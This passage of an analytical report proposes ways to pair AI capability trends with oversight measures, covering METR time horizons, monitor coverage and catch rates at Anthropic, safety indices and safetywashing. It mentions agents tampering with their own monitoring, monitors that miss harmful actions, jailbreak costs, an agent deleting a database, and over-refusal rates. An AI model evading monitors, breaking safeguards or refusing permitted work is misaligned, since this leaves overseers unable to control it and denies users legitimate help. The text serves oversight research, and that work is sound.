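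New tasks extend the range that can be measured but can make old and new results hard to compare. A reader who joined the 12-hour estimate from February 2026 to the 27-hour estimate from November would infer a doubling time of almost eight months, more than twice METR's figure. The two estimates come from different tasks, and the earlier one was very uncertain. A dashboard builder can join two such series properly only by testing some of the same models on both sets of tasks. METR (2026) partly did this when it enlarged its task set in January, keeping the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and using new ones for later models. The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days.

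The other difficulty is measuring progress on tasks that have no answer key. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The best performance on this task still rose in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar", but nobody can calculate a doubling time from these ratings. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

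These tasks matter because much real work resembles them. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, not even the two with the highest ECI scores, met Epoch AI's standard for its employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared in-house results from OpenAI and Google with time horizons projected from ECI scores. At an 80 per cent success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

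Naam's comparison is good evidence against treating a 27-hour horizon as three days of an employee's job. METR gives the same warning, and has found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check scores it. The comparison does not show that METR mismeasured its tasks, because the long horizons are projections from another index and the companies tested a different kind of work.

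### Success half the time and success nearly every time

The 50 per cent horizon is the easiest to estimate, but many risks depend on a different success rate. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts, reports METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. Those two points determine the curve and give a *β* of about 0.81. Extending the curve to 99 per cent gives a horizon of roughly half a minute.

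That last number is only a rough guide. METR publishes no 99 per cent horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. Even the 50 and 80 per cent horizons depend on the shape of the curve. METR found that reasonable alternatives could double the 80 per cent horizons of recent models and cut their 50 per cent horizons by up to 35 per cent.

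A low success rate can be enough for an attacker, who loses little by failing and can try again. If each attempt to break into a network had an independent 50 per cent chance of working, five attempts would give a 97 per cent chance of at least one success. In practice, failures tend to repeat on the same task. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third, so retrying would help only with the rest. But a criminal who can choose among thousands of networks can succeed by attacking only the easy ones. The 50 per cent horizon is therefore a sensible warning level for misuse, and may even come too late.

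To track the risk of accidents in work that people hand over without checking, a dashboard should use the 80 per cent horizon or a stricter one. The 50 per cent horizon would greatly exaggerate how much they can safely delegate. A hospital that lets an agent adjust drug doses, for example, needs it to be right almost always, and errors accumulate over a long job. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time.

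### Users, cost and permissions

Risk can grow even when capability does not. Suppose a company releases a model in January and never improves it. When the model can change live systems, such as databases or payment accounts, it makes a damaging error once in 10,000 tasks.

| | January | December |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks a month | 1 million | 10 million |
| Share of tasks in which the agent can change live systems | 5% | 20% |
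| Damaging errors per task with such access | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Damaging errors a month | 5 | 200 |

Both capability series would stay flat all year while damage rose 40-fold. Increased use accounts for a factor of ten and expanded permissions for a factor of four, so a dashboard that showed only the number of users would miss part of the rise.

User counts are the most familiar measure of deployment and probably the weakest. They count a person who asks for a recipe once a month the same as an engineer who runs a hundred agents all day. They also have a ceiling, because a service with a billion users can double only about three times before it runs out of people. Counting tasks is better, especially when they are sorted by purpose. The OECD describes how Anthropic's Economic Index did this by matching millions of Claude conversations to a catalogue of work tasks, although the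 analysis covered only chat.

Cost per result is the price of getting a given task done to a given standard. It differs from the price of a model's output, because a cheap model that needs ten attempts may cost more than an expensive one that needs one. Falling costs can change risk abruptly. Suppose one fraudulent phone call in a thousand brings in $1,000, so the average call earns $1. If each call costs $2, criminals have no reason to make them, and the same is true at $1.10. At 20 cents, the average call makes a profit, and the main limit on criminals is the number of phones they can ring. A dashboard could mark the break-even cost of $1 as a threshold and show it beside banks' capacity to block payments.

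The cost of building a model also matters, because it limits who can have one that isn't subject to a company's safeguards. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given capability falls about sixfold a year, with a range from no fall to 50-fold. At sixfold a year, a model that took $100 million of computing to train would take less than $3 million two years later, even if the price of computing stayed the same.

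Permissions are the hardest of these to measure and the most closely connected to accidents. A workable indicator would be the share of agent tasks in which the agent can spend money, delete data or send messages without a person approving the action. Companies that host agents have much of this information in their logs. They would need a common definition of "approval", which could mean anything from reading each command to clicking a box once a day.

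### Four tests for a growth measure

A measure of growth is useful on a paired dashboard if it has room to rise, keeps its meaning over time, relates to a named risk and is hard to optimise for. None of the candidate measures does well on all four criteria.

| Measure | Range before saturation | Comparability over time | Link to a named risk | Resistance to being optimised for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
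| ECI | Long, if harder benchmarks keep arriving | Good where results overlap | Weak, except for its scores by field | Moderate, since a company must improve on many tests |
| Time horizon | About 16 hours on the old tasks, longer on the new | Needs the same models tested on old and new tasks | Fair for hacking and other technical work | Moderate, since most tasks are private |
| Users | Ends at the world's population | Good with a fixed definition | Weak | Poor, since companies gain by counting generously |
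| Cost per result | No practical limit | Good for a fixed task | Strong where the break-even price is known | Fair, if outsiders choose the task |
| Permissions | Ends when every agent has full access | Depends on a fixed definition of approval | Strong for accidents | Poor, if companies classify their own agents |

The last column needs the most care because companies train models on whatever they can score automatically. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, which companies had targeted. Training a model on similar tasks does make it better at them, but its score then overstates its ability elsewhere. METR keeps about 85 per cent of its tasks private and has people review runs in which an agent may have cheated. Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, doesn't solve the problem because, as Kaplan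 (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, it leaves out the later stage of reinforcement learning.

Companies now want high capability scores because these attract customers. If a dashboard score above 155 obliged them to delay a release, they would instead have an incentive to score lower. They could do so by testing a model with poor tools or too little computing time, because benchmark results depend heavily on both. Whoever runs the tests should therefore have a reason to get the best performance out of the model.

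### Models that outsiders cannot test

Every public series lags behind the strongest existing models. METR publishes horizons only for public models, and it skips some of those for lack of staff. A company may use a new model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and a company withholds its best model for six months, that model could have about three times the public horizon, or about 86 hours when the public figure is 27 hours.

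The hidden models matter most for risks that arise inside the companies, such as an agent that tampers with its own monitoring or speeds up AI research beyond anyone's ability to check it. Giving outside experts access helps only in part. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its broad conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

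Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the public cannot see what happens inside these labs, and proposes that outside evaluators monitor internal figures. Until such figures are published regularly, a public dashboard should label its capability line as a minimum and show the release date of the model that set it. Companies could narrow this gap in public knowledge without revealing their methods if they reported the time horizon of their strongest internal model each quarter and an independent tester confirmed it.

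## Measuring oversight inside AI companies

Outsiders can test a released model, but they can't see how an AI company checks the AI agents working on its own systems. These agents now do much of the work of building new models. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its software, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Agents' mistakes that nobody catches can end up in the next model. A dashboard therefore needs to show a measure of oversight inside AI companies beside the growth of AI-led research.

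*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposed fourteen metrics for tracking how far AI has taken over AI research and how this affects oversight.

### Oversight needed, possible and achieved

Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI research as the extent to which people understand the research process and use that understanding to control it, for example by finding errors in AI-written code. Oversight demand is the amount of oversight the research needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to provide it, which depends on knowledge, staff time and monitoring tools. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved.

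Suppose a company's agents produce 1,000 code changes a week that need careful human review. Its engineers have the skill and time to review 800, but a release deadline is close and they review only 500. Capacity is 800, achievement is 500, and the gap between the reviews needed and the reviews done is 500. If the company hires enough reviewers to raise capacity to 1,000 but deadline pressure keeps reviews at 500, the gap stays at 500. Anyone who looked only at the number of reviewers would think the company had solved the problem. Chan and colleagues name cost and negligence as reasons companies may leave capacity unused.

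Automation can narrow or widen the gap. Agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept. Researchers who no longer have to write code could spend the time checking it. But agents also produce much more work to check, engineers who stop writing code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors, and faster progress makes each decision more consequential.

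Chan and colleagues track changes in oversight demand rather than its absolute level. Oversight costs money and slows research, and people disagree about how much money and speed to give up for safety. A manager might think that 300 of the 1,000 changes need careful review, while a regulator wants all of them reviewed. Both can still agree that demand has risen if the agents start producing twice as many changes at the same error rate.

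This avoids an argument that no data could settle, but it means a dashboard can use changes in demand and achievement to show whether the gap between them is widening, but not how wide it is. To state a safety margin, someone still has to judge how much oversight is enough, and there are no agreed trigger values.

### Metrics that could form a pair

Data on defects that escaped review come closest to measuring the gap itself. Chan and colleagues want companies to randomly sample AI-generated work, such as code changes and analyses of experiments, and record who or what reviewed each item, which defects it had, how severe they were and when they were found.

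Suppose agents make 1,000 code changes in a month and 50 have serious defects. Reviewers catch 40, so 10 escape. A year later the agents make 5,000 changes a month, 250 have serious defects, and reviewers catch 200. The defect rate is still 5 per cent and reviewers still catch 80 per cent of defects, but 50 now escape each month instead of 10. A dashboard should show both the catch rate and the number of escaped defects, because the first measures the quality of review and the second is a closer measure of the damage.

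Some defects take months to surface, so the latest figures look too good. A company could reduce this distortion by counting only defects found within, say, 90 days of each change. The count would still leave out errors that nobody notices. Chan and colleagues warn that existing checks may be better at finding human mistakes than AI ones.

Researcher time is a more direct measure of effort. Software could record how long people spend writing code, directing agents and reviewing what agents produce. Anthropic's October 2026 study of its own workforce suggests that people can read little of that output. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) reports that by August, the agents employees had started were working six hours for every hour their users worked. Reading everything the agents wrote would have taken even non-technical staff more than half their working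 week.

But time spent on review is a poor measure of attention. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, describes approval fatigue, in which someone who has answered twenty requests for permission simply approves the next one. A log would still record that approval as oversight. Neely also cautions against relying on the figure in Fortin's title, because it counts an agent that waits overnight for an employee to return as held up by a person.

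Chan and colleagues propose a short survey for each high-stakes decision, such as starting a large training run or releasing a model. Staff would record what oversight they had exercised and whether AI had suggested the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged. A dashboard could then pair the share of these decisions that followed an AI recommendation with the share of those recommendations that someone had checked independently. Staff might understate AI's role to protect their reputations, so an outside evaluator should compare some of the answers with the underlying documents.

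Staff numbers mostly measure capacity, and they are useful only when companies break them down by team. A fall may mean that AI has replaced researchers, and it leaves fewer people to check the work. A stable number doesn't rule out spreading automation, because companies may keep hiring people for the tasks that AI can't yet do.

Compute shares show how a company divides its computing power among activities. If a larger share goes to running models internally, agents are probably doing more of the research. Chan and colleagues also suggest tracking computing costs as a share of all research spending. Both figures indicate how much automation there is to oversee, but not whether anyone is overseeing it.

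A company could compare safety progress with capability progress by testing AI on tasks from both kinds of research, or by measuring how much AI speeds up its safety teams and its other teams. Safety research may be harder to accelerate because its results are harder to measure. If AI makes safety research twice as productive and capability research three times as productive, safety is falling behind, although nobody knows how much safety research a given level of capability requires.

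Staff surveys are the cheapest way to get such figures, but they are weak evidence. In March 2026, the median respondent among 130 research employees at Anthropic estimated a fourfold increase in output from AI. The company thought the true gain was somewhat smaller. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk. It criticised the survey's sample size and framing, and noted that people have trouble answering such questions accurately.

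### Anthropic's measurements of itself

In September 2026 Anthropic published three measurements of its own operations: how much AI research AI does, how well people and software oversee agents' actions, and how it allocates computing. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company as saying it included computing because computing is among the easiest inputs to verify. The values below come from a Korean-language summary by Park (2026), *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*.

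| Measurement | Published value | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Internal AI research work that AI led | 26% | August 2026 |
| Work in which AI at least collaborated | Over 90% | August 2026 |
| Work that AI did fully autonomously | 0% | August 2026 |
| Agent actions that passed through a monitor | 100% | August 2026 |
| Agent actions that the monitors blocked | 0.002% | August 2026 |
| Human reviews | About 50 a week | August 2026 |
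| Safety's share of computing for AI research | 6% | 13–20 July 2026 |
| Safety's share of computing for AI-led research | 12% | 13–20 July 2026 |

The meaning of each percentage depends on its denominator. The 26 per cent is a share of the AI research work inside the company, and that total can grow when AI takes on work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes to Anthropic's software that the engineer supervising it thought would have taken a person four years. Suppose people lead 74 research tasks and AI leads 26. If AI then takes on 48 tasks that would otherwise have been left undone, it leads 74 out of 148. Its share rises from 26 to 50 per cent, although people still lead 74 tasks.

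The automation figure also depends on an AI model that acts as judge. To make their figures comparable, companies would have to use the same method and have an outsider or another company's model check the judge.

The 6 per cent is a share of the computing used for AI research, which excludes the computing that serves customers. The figure covers a single week, so one large experiment could have shifted it noticeably. It also depends on what counts as safety research. Park writes that outsiders could check the figure if the company published its categories and let them reclassify a random sample of the computing.

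The 12 per cent figure contains some good news for safety. If AI-led work used a fraction *a* of all research computing, then AI led

$$\frac{0.12a}{0.06}=2a \quad\text{of safety computing, and}\quad \frac{0.88a}{0.94}\approx 0.94a \quad\text{of the rest.}$$

AI therefore led about twice as large a share of safety research as of other research, measured by computing used. Safety teams may have been quicker to automate their work, or their automated experiments may just use a lot of computing.

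Safety research can also receive more computing while its share falls. If a company doubles its research computing from 100 units to 200 and safety's share falls from 6 to 4 per cent, safety research goes from 6 units to 8 while all other research goes from 94 to 192. A dashboard should show the amounts for both safety and other research, because safety teams in this case have more computing, but about a third less relative to the research they have to keep up with.

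### Coverage without a catch rate

The coverage figure of 100 per cent means that every agent action passes through a monitor. It doesn't measure how many harmful actions the monitors recognise, and neither does the blocking rate. Suppose agents take 10 million actions in a week and the monitors block 200 of them, or 0.002 per cent. Of those 200, 150 are harmful and 50 are false alarms.

| Harmful actions in the week | Caught | Missed | Catch rate |
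|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 150 | 10 | 94% |
| 3,000 | 150 | 2,850 | 5% |

Anthropic's published figures would look the same in both cases. A change in the blocking rate would be just as ambiguous, because the rate could fall when agents behave better or when monitors detect less misbehavior.

The current 50 human reviews a week are too few to establish how often monitors allow harmful actions. Anthropic's busiest internal platform alone had about 30,000 agents active at once, or 600 for each weekly review. Even if reviewers picked all 50 actions at random from those that monitors had allowed, they would check only 2,600 in a year. If they found nothing harmful, they could be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate was below about 3/2,600, or 0.12 per cent. At that rate, monitors could still allow more than 11,000 harmful actions in a week of 10 million actions.

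Anthropic has published one figure that is closer to a catch rate. In a retrospective test, an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai before they reached users. That is a real improvement, since the checks in use at the time had missed all of these bugs. But the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If bugs escaped the older checks at the same rate per line, eight times as many would escape, and the new reviewer would reduce that to a little over five times the 2024 level. It would have to catch seven eighths of them to return to that level. Anthropic acknowledges that lines of code overstate useful output, but each line can still contain a bug.

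Figures on how much effort goes into managing agents are also hard to interpret. Neely reports that the share of Anthropic's agent sessions devoted to this work, which includes building monitors and checking output, rose from 10 to 22 per cent in six months. Fortin reports that engineers were submitting code at five times the rate of six months earlier. If the number of agent sessions also grew fivefold, management work grew 11-fold, faster than code submissions. But management work also includes writing instructions for agents, so checking may have grown much less. These figures measure activity and are consistent with either a growing or a shrinking safety margin.

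*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) found that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. A company could therefore keep its coverage at 100 per cent while the quality of its monitoring declined.

The most useful addition to Anthropic's figures would be the share of known faults that its monitors detect, confirmed by independent tests. Park lists both among the things outsiders would need. A dashboard could then pair the number of agent actions with an estimate of how many harmful actions the monitors miss. The safety margin would be the difference between the number of harmful actions missed and the number the company can contain before they do damage.

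### METR's estimate of research speed

The best evidence that outsiders have gathered inside an AI company is about capability growth rather than safety margins. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much faster Anthropic's research was moving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

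METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true factor were near 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

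The factor fell to 1.4 when the calculation included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised a previous estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that public models alone could support the view that the pace had hardly changed.

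The width of METR's range matters a great deal for planning protection. In the earlier example, the auditors' checks worked on tasks of up to 96 hours, and the agents' task length doubled three times in the year it took to build better checks. If a speed-up by a factor *s* gives 3*s* doublings in that year instead, the highest safe limit is 96 / 2<sup>3*s*</sup> hours.

| Speed-up | Doublings in a year | Highest safe task length |
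|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 12 hours |
| 1.3 | 3.9 | 6.4 hours |
| 2 | 6 | 1.5 hours |
| 3 | 9 | 11 minutes |

A dashboard that showed only "twice as fast" would leave out the 34-fold difference between the lower and upper limits of METR's range. The evidence also comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, so the acceleration may not extend to more complex work, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

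METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training computing did not explain the change. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this leaves out the computing used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more computing to test their ideas. Tadepalli uses a model in which

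$$\text{software progress} \propto (\text{research labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research computing})^{0.45}$$

If computing stays fixed, labour has to increase 3.5-fold to double the rate of progress. If labour and computing grow together, each only has to double, and on a logarithmic scale labour accounts for 55 per cent of the gain. Tadepalli's own estimate of AI's share is below half.

The answer affects how much there is to oversee. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, assumes that computing has not sped up in this way and that new ideas become harder to find. She infers that AI may be increasing researchers' effective labour about tenfold. If so, the amount of work to check may have grown much faster than the models' capabilities. If Tadepalli is right, the increase is smaller, and limits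 on research computing would slow progress more. Companies could help settle this by publishing how much computing they use for experiments every quarter.

### What the redactions removed

Cotra writes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, the shortages that might slow research. Readers can therefore examine the evidence that progress has sped up, but they can't properly judge Tadepalli's objection or METR's finding that no clear bottleneck blocks further acceleration.

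METR's agreement with Anthropic limited the damage from redactions by allowing METR to disclose that they had taken place and whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This lets readers see which conclusions they are taking on trust. A dashboard could show this too by marking each value as public, checked by an outsider, or reported only by the company.

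A lack of redactions is not a sign of better access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was published in October 2026 with nothing redacted, although Anthropic could have vetoed it. But the review was based only on Anthropic's own internal report. The later assessment had much of its evidence redacted, yet it drew on far more of the company's data.

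Even accurate self-reporting can mislead near a threshold. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put the speed-up that AI gave its research at less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Publishing the central estimate with its range would have shown readers how close it was to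 2.

Companies have the least reason to publish the figures that reveal the most about oversight. Chan and colleagues rate staff surveys as low in sensitivity, defects that escaped review as moderate to high, and AI's role in major decisions as high. They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish industry-wide totals. Confidential reports would give officials the figures they need, but careful companies would offset a careless one in an industry average. Publishing the lowest catch rate alongside the average, without naming the company, would reduce that problem.

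Anthropic plans to host independent evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its own risk assessment teams' access. They could confirm a catch rate, the number of escaped defects and the amount of computing used for safety without revealing how the monitors work or what the company is building. The evaluators should agree on the list of figures before they see the results, so the company cannot withhold a number because it turned out badly.

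## Scoring the safety of AI models and companies

Unless independent evaluators begin to confirm oversight figures from inside AI companies, most people will judge AI safety by published scores. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades how AI companies conduct themselves. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests how models respond to harmful and harmless requests. Neither score, if paired with a capability curve, would show whether protection is sufficient for what the models can do.

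### Seven experts and nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The table gives the grades of the three leading companies.

| Domain | Indicators | Example of an indicator | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | Results on public safety benchmarks | B- | C | C |
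| Safety frameworks | 4 | Measurable thresholds that trigger a response | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | 4 | A strategy for controlling AI that exceeds human abilities | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Protection for whistleblowers | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | 10 | Publication of a model's standing instructions | B+ | B- | B- |
| Overall | 37 | | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |

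Meta got a D+ (1.32), and Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87) each got a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents. They also sent each company 35 questions, which five of the nine answered. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew best, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), and chose their own weights for the indicators in each domain. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domains.

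Experts can consider things that no automated test covers. For example, they criticised OpenAI because its leaders can override its internal safety advisory group, and Anthropic because it weakened a promise to pause development unilaterally. But experts depend on what companies disclose. The institute admits it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice, and it leaves out how well companies protect their models from theft because they rarely publish this.

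Some of the information-sharing indicators measure agreement with the institute more than safety, because a careful company could decline to do what they track. One is whether the company answered the institute's own survey, and another is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

In the overall grade, a high score in one domain can also fully offset a low score in another. Anthropic's B+ for sharing information offsets its D+ for existential safety, although openness about a model's instructions would not help much if the company lost control of the model. If the lowest domain set the overall grade, Anthropic and OpenAI would each get a D+, Google DeepMind would get a D and the other six would fail.

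### Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the company's Safety Index on 1 December. The index combines five tests. Four are the company's versions of the public tests FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. The fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, checks whether models still refuse harmful requests when users try common tricks to get round refusals.

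The index also counts how often a model answers harmless requests on similar subjects, because a model that refused everything would be useless but would score as perfectly safe on a test of harmful requests alone. Scale Labs describes FORTRESS as pairing every harmful prompt with a harmless one, so it already tests both.

*RefusalBench*, which tests models on questions about biology, shows why both measures are needed. Nine models refused at least 95 per cent of the clearly dangerous questions, but their refusal rates on harmless ones ranged from 3 to 91 per cent, and a biologist would find the model with the highest rate almost unusable.

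Artificial Analysis takes a weighted mean of the two rates, with more weight on refusals. For example, it could be an arithmetic mean in which refusals count twice as much as answers.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and useful | 95% | 97% | 96 |
| Careful but overcautious | 95% | 9% | 66 |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 67 |
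| Refuses half of harmful requests | 50% | 100% | 67 |

The last two models tie, although one never helps a criminal and the other does so half the time. Different weights would produce different ties, but any arithmetic mean lets usefulness make up for some danger. That is reasonable for a business choosing a model, the reader Artificial Analysis has in mind, but a dashboard about safety margins should show the refusal rate separately.

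The index covers harms that almost everyone condemns, such as child abuse and help with chemical or biological weapons. It leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right answer depends more on judgement or context. Tests for harmful actions by agents are planned for later. The index would not have tested for the kind of fault that led an agent to delete a company's database in 2025, because nobody had made a harmful request.

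Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services. It runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, without the separate software that screens requests and answers. This is a sensible way to test for misuse, since a criminal who downloads a model can leave out the screening. But it means comparing some companies' whole systems of safeguards with other companies' models alone.

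### Better than the others and good enough

Suppose outside testers measure how many hours an expert needs to break each company's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. In the first year, the models are modestly useful to attackers, who give up after 20 hours. By the second year, the models are much more useful, and attackers will spend 80 hours.

| Company | Hours to break, year 1 | Rank | Margin | Hours to break, year 2 | Rank | Margin |
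|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 2 | +20 | 60 | 1 | −20 |
| B | 50 | 1 | +30 | 45 | 3 | −35 |
| C | 30 | 3 | +10 | 55 | 2 | −25 |

Every company has gone from having enough protection to having too little, even though the industry average has improved by a third and Company A has improved its safeguards by half, rising to first place.

Grading against a fixed standard avoids only part of this problem. The Future of Life Institute told its experts to use absolute standards rather than compare companies, and the highest grade they gave was a C+. They also came close to judging whether safety efforts were sufficient when they called efforts on existential safety "entirely inadequate". But the grade does not show how much protection a company's models need, so nobody can calculate a safety margin from it. Stuart Russell, one of the experts, says on the institute's website that companies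 have backed away from promises to release systems only with safety measures appropriate to the systems' capabilities. Companies would have had to work out such a margin to keep those promises.

Readers can easily mistake a relative safety result for an absolute one. Krishan (2026) begins *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* by calling Anthropic the safest AI company in the world according to independent experts, who had ranked it first of nine companies but given it a mediocre grade. To prevent this misreading, the industry consortium MLCommons warns in its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* that a good grade means low risk compared with models available today, not that a system is free of risk.

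Some testers report results in units that are easier to compare with a threat, such as money. The research organisation FAR.AI measured what it would cost an attacker to break the safeguards of four models reliably. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but an attacker could break those of either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300. A dashboard builder can compare that cost with what criminals can spend. The lowest cost is more informative than the average because an attacker who can choose among similarly capable models will pick the cheapest to break.

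FAR.AI also proposes a minimum standard for safeguards, based on defences that leading developers already use. This makes the standard hard to dismiss as impractical, but it also means the standard would be too low if nobody in the industry had adequate defences.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists results separately for each hazard. The chance that one attempt breaks a model's safeguards against chemical misuse is 1.4 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be 51 per cent for Astra and 95 per cent for Neon. With 200 attempts, Astra's would rise to 94 per cent. These probabilities are probably too high, because real attempts are not independent and companies can ban users who keep trying. But Astra's fourfold lead may give little extra protection against a patient attacker,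 and whether 1.4 per cent is low enough depends on how many attempts the company allows.

### Safety benchmarks that follow capability

A safety score can in fact measure capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how common this is. They used principal component analysis to combine the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary capability benchmarks into one capability score per model. These scores captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the results.

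They then compared this score with the models' results on safety benchmarks, using Spearman's correlation. A value of 1 means the two measures rank the models in the same order, and −1 means the order is reversed. They scored every benchmark so that a higher result meant a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a good result requires | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 0.89 |
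| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting attack prompts written by people | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

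Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so the first four rows are at least as closely tied to capability as a typical capability test is. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. A company could raise its scores on these benchmarks by training a larger model and then announce progress on safety, which the researchers call "safetywashing".

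One of their cases shows how a formula can cause the problem. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where 1 is right and 0 is wrong. Lower is better. Suppose one model is right 60 per cent of the time and always reports 60 per cent confidence. Its calibration is perfect, but its Brier score is

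$$0.6 \times (0.6-1)^2 + 0.4 \times (0.6-0)^2 = 0.24$$

Another model is right 95 per cent of the time, but its stated confidence is always 100 per cent. It is overconfident, yet its Brier score is only 0.05 because it makes few mistakes. Across language models, Brier results had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. When Ren and colleagues measured only the gap between confidence and accuracy, the correlation fell to 0.20.

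A measure of this kind is useless as the second half of a pair. If a safety score *S* follows capability *C* exactly, so that *S* = *a* + *bC*, then

$$S - C = a + (b-1)\,C$$

and the supposed margin depends on nothing but capability. Both lines on the chart would rise together, and readers would conclude that protection was keeping up even if nobody had worked on it. A strong negative correlation is no better. The biology score in the last row falls as models learn more about dangerous biology, so it is really a measure of capability turned upside down, and it belongs on the growth side of the dashboard.

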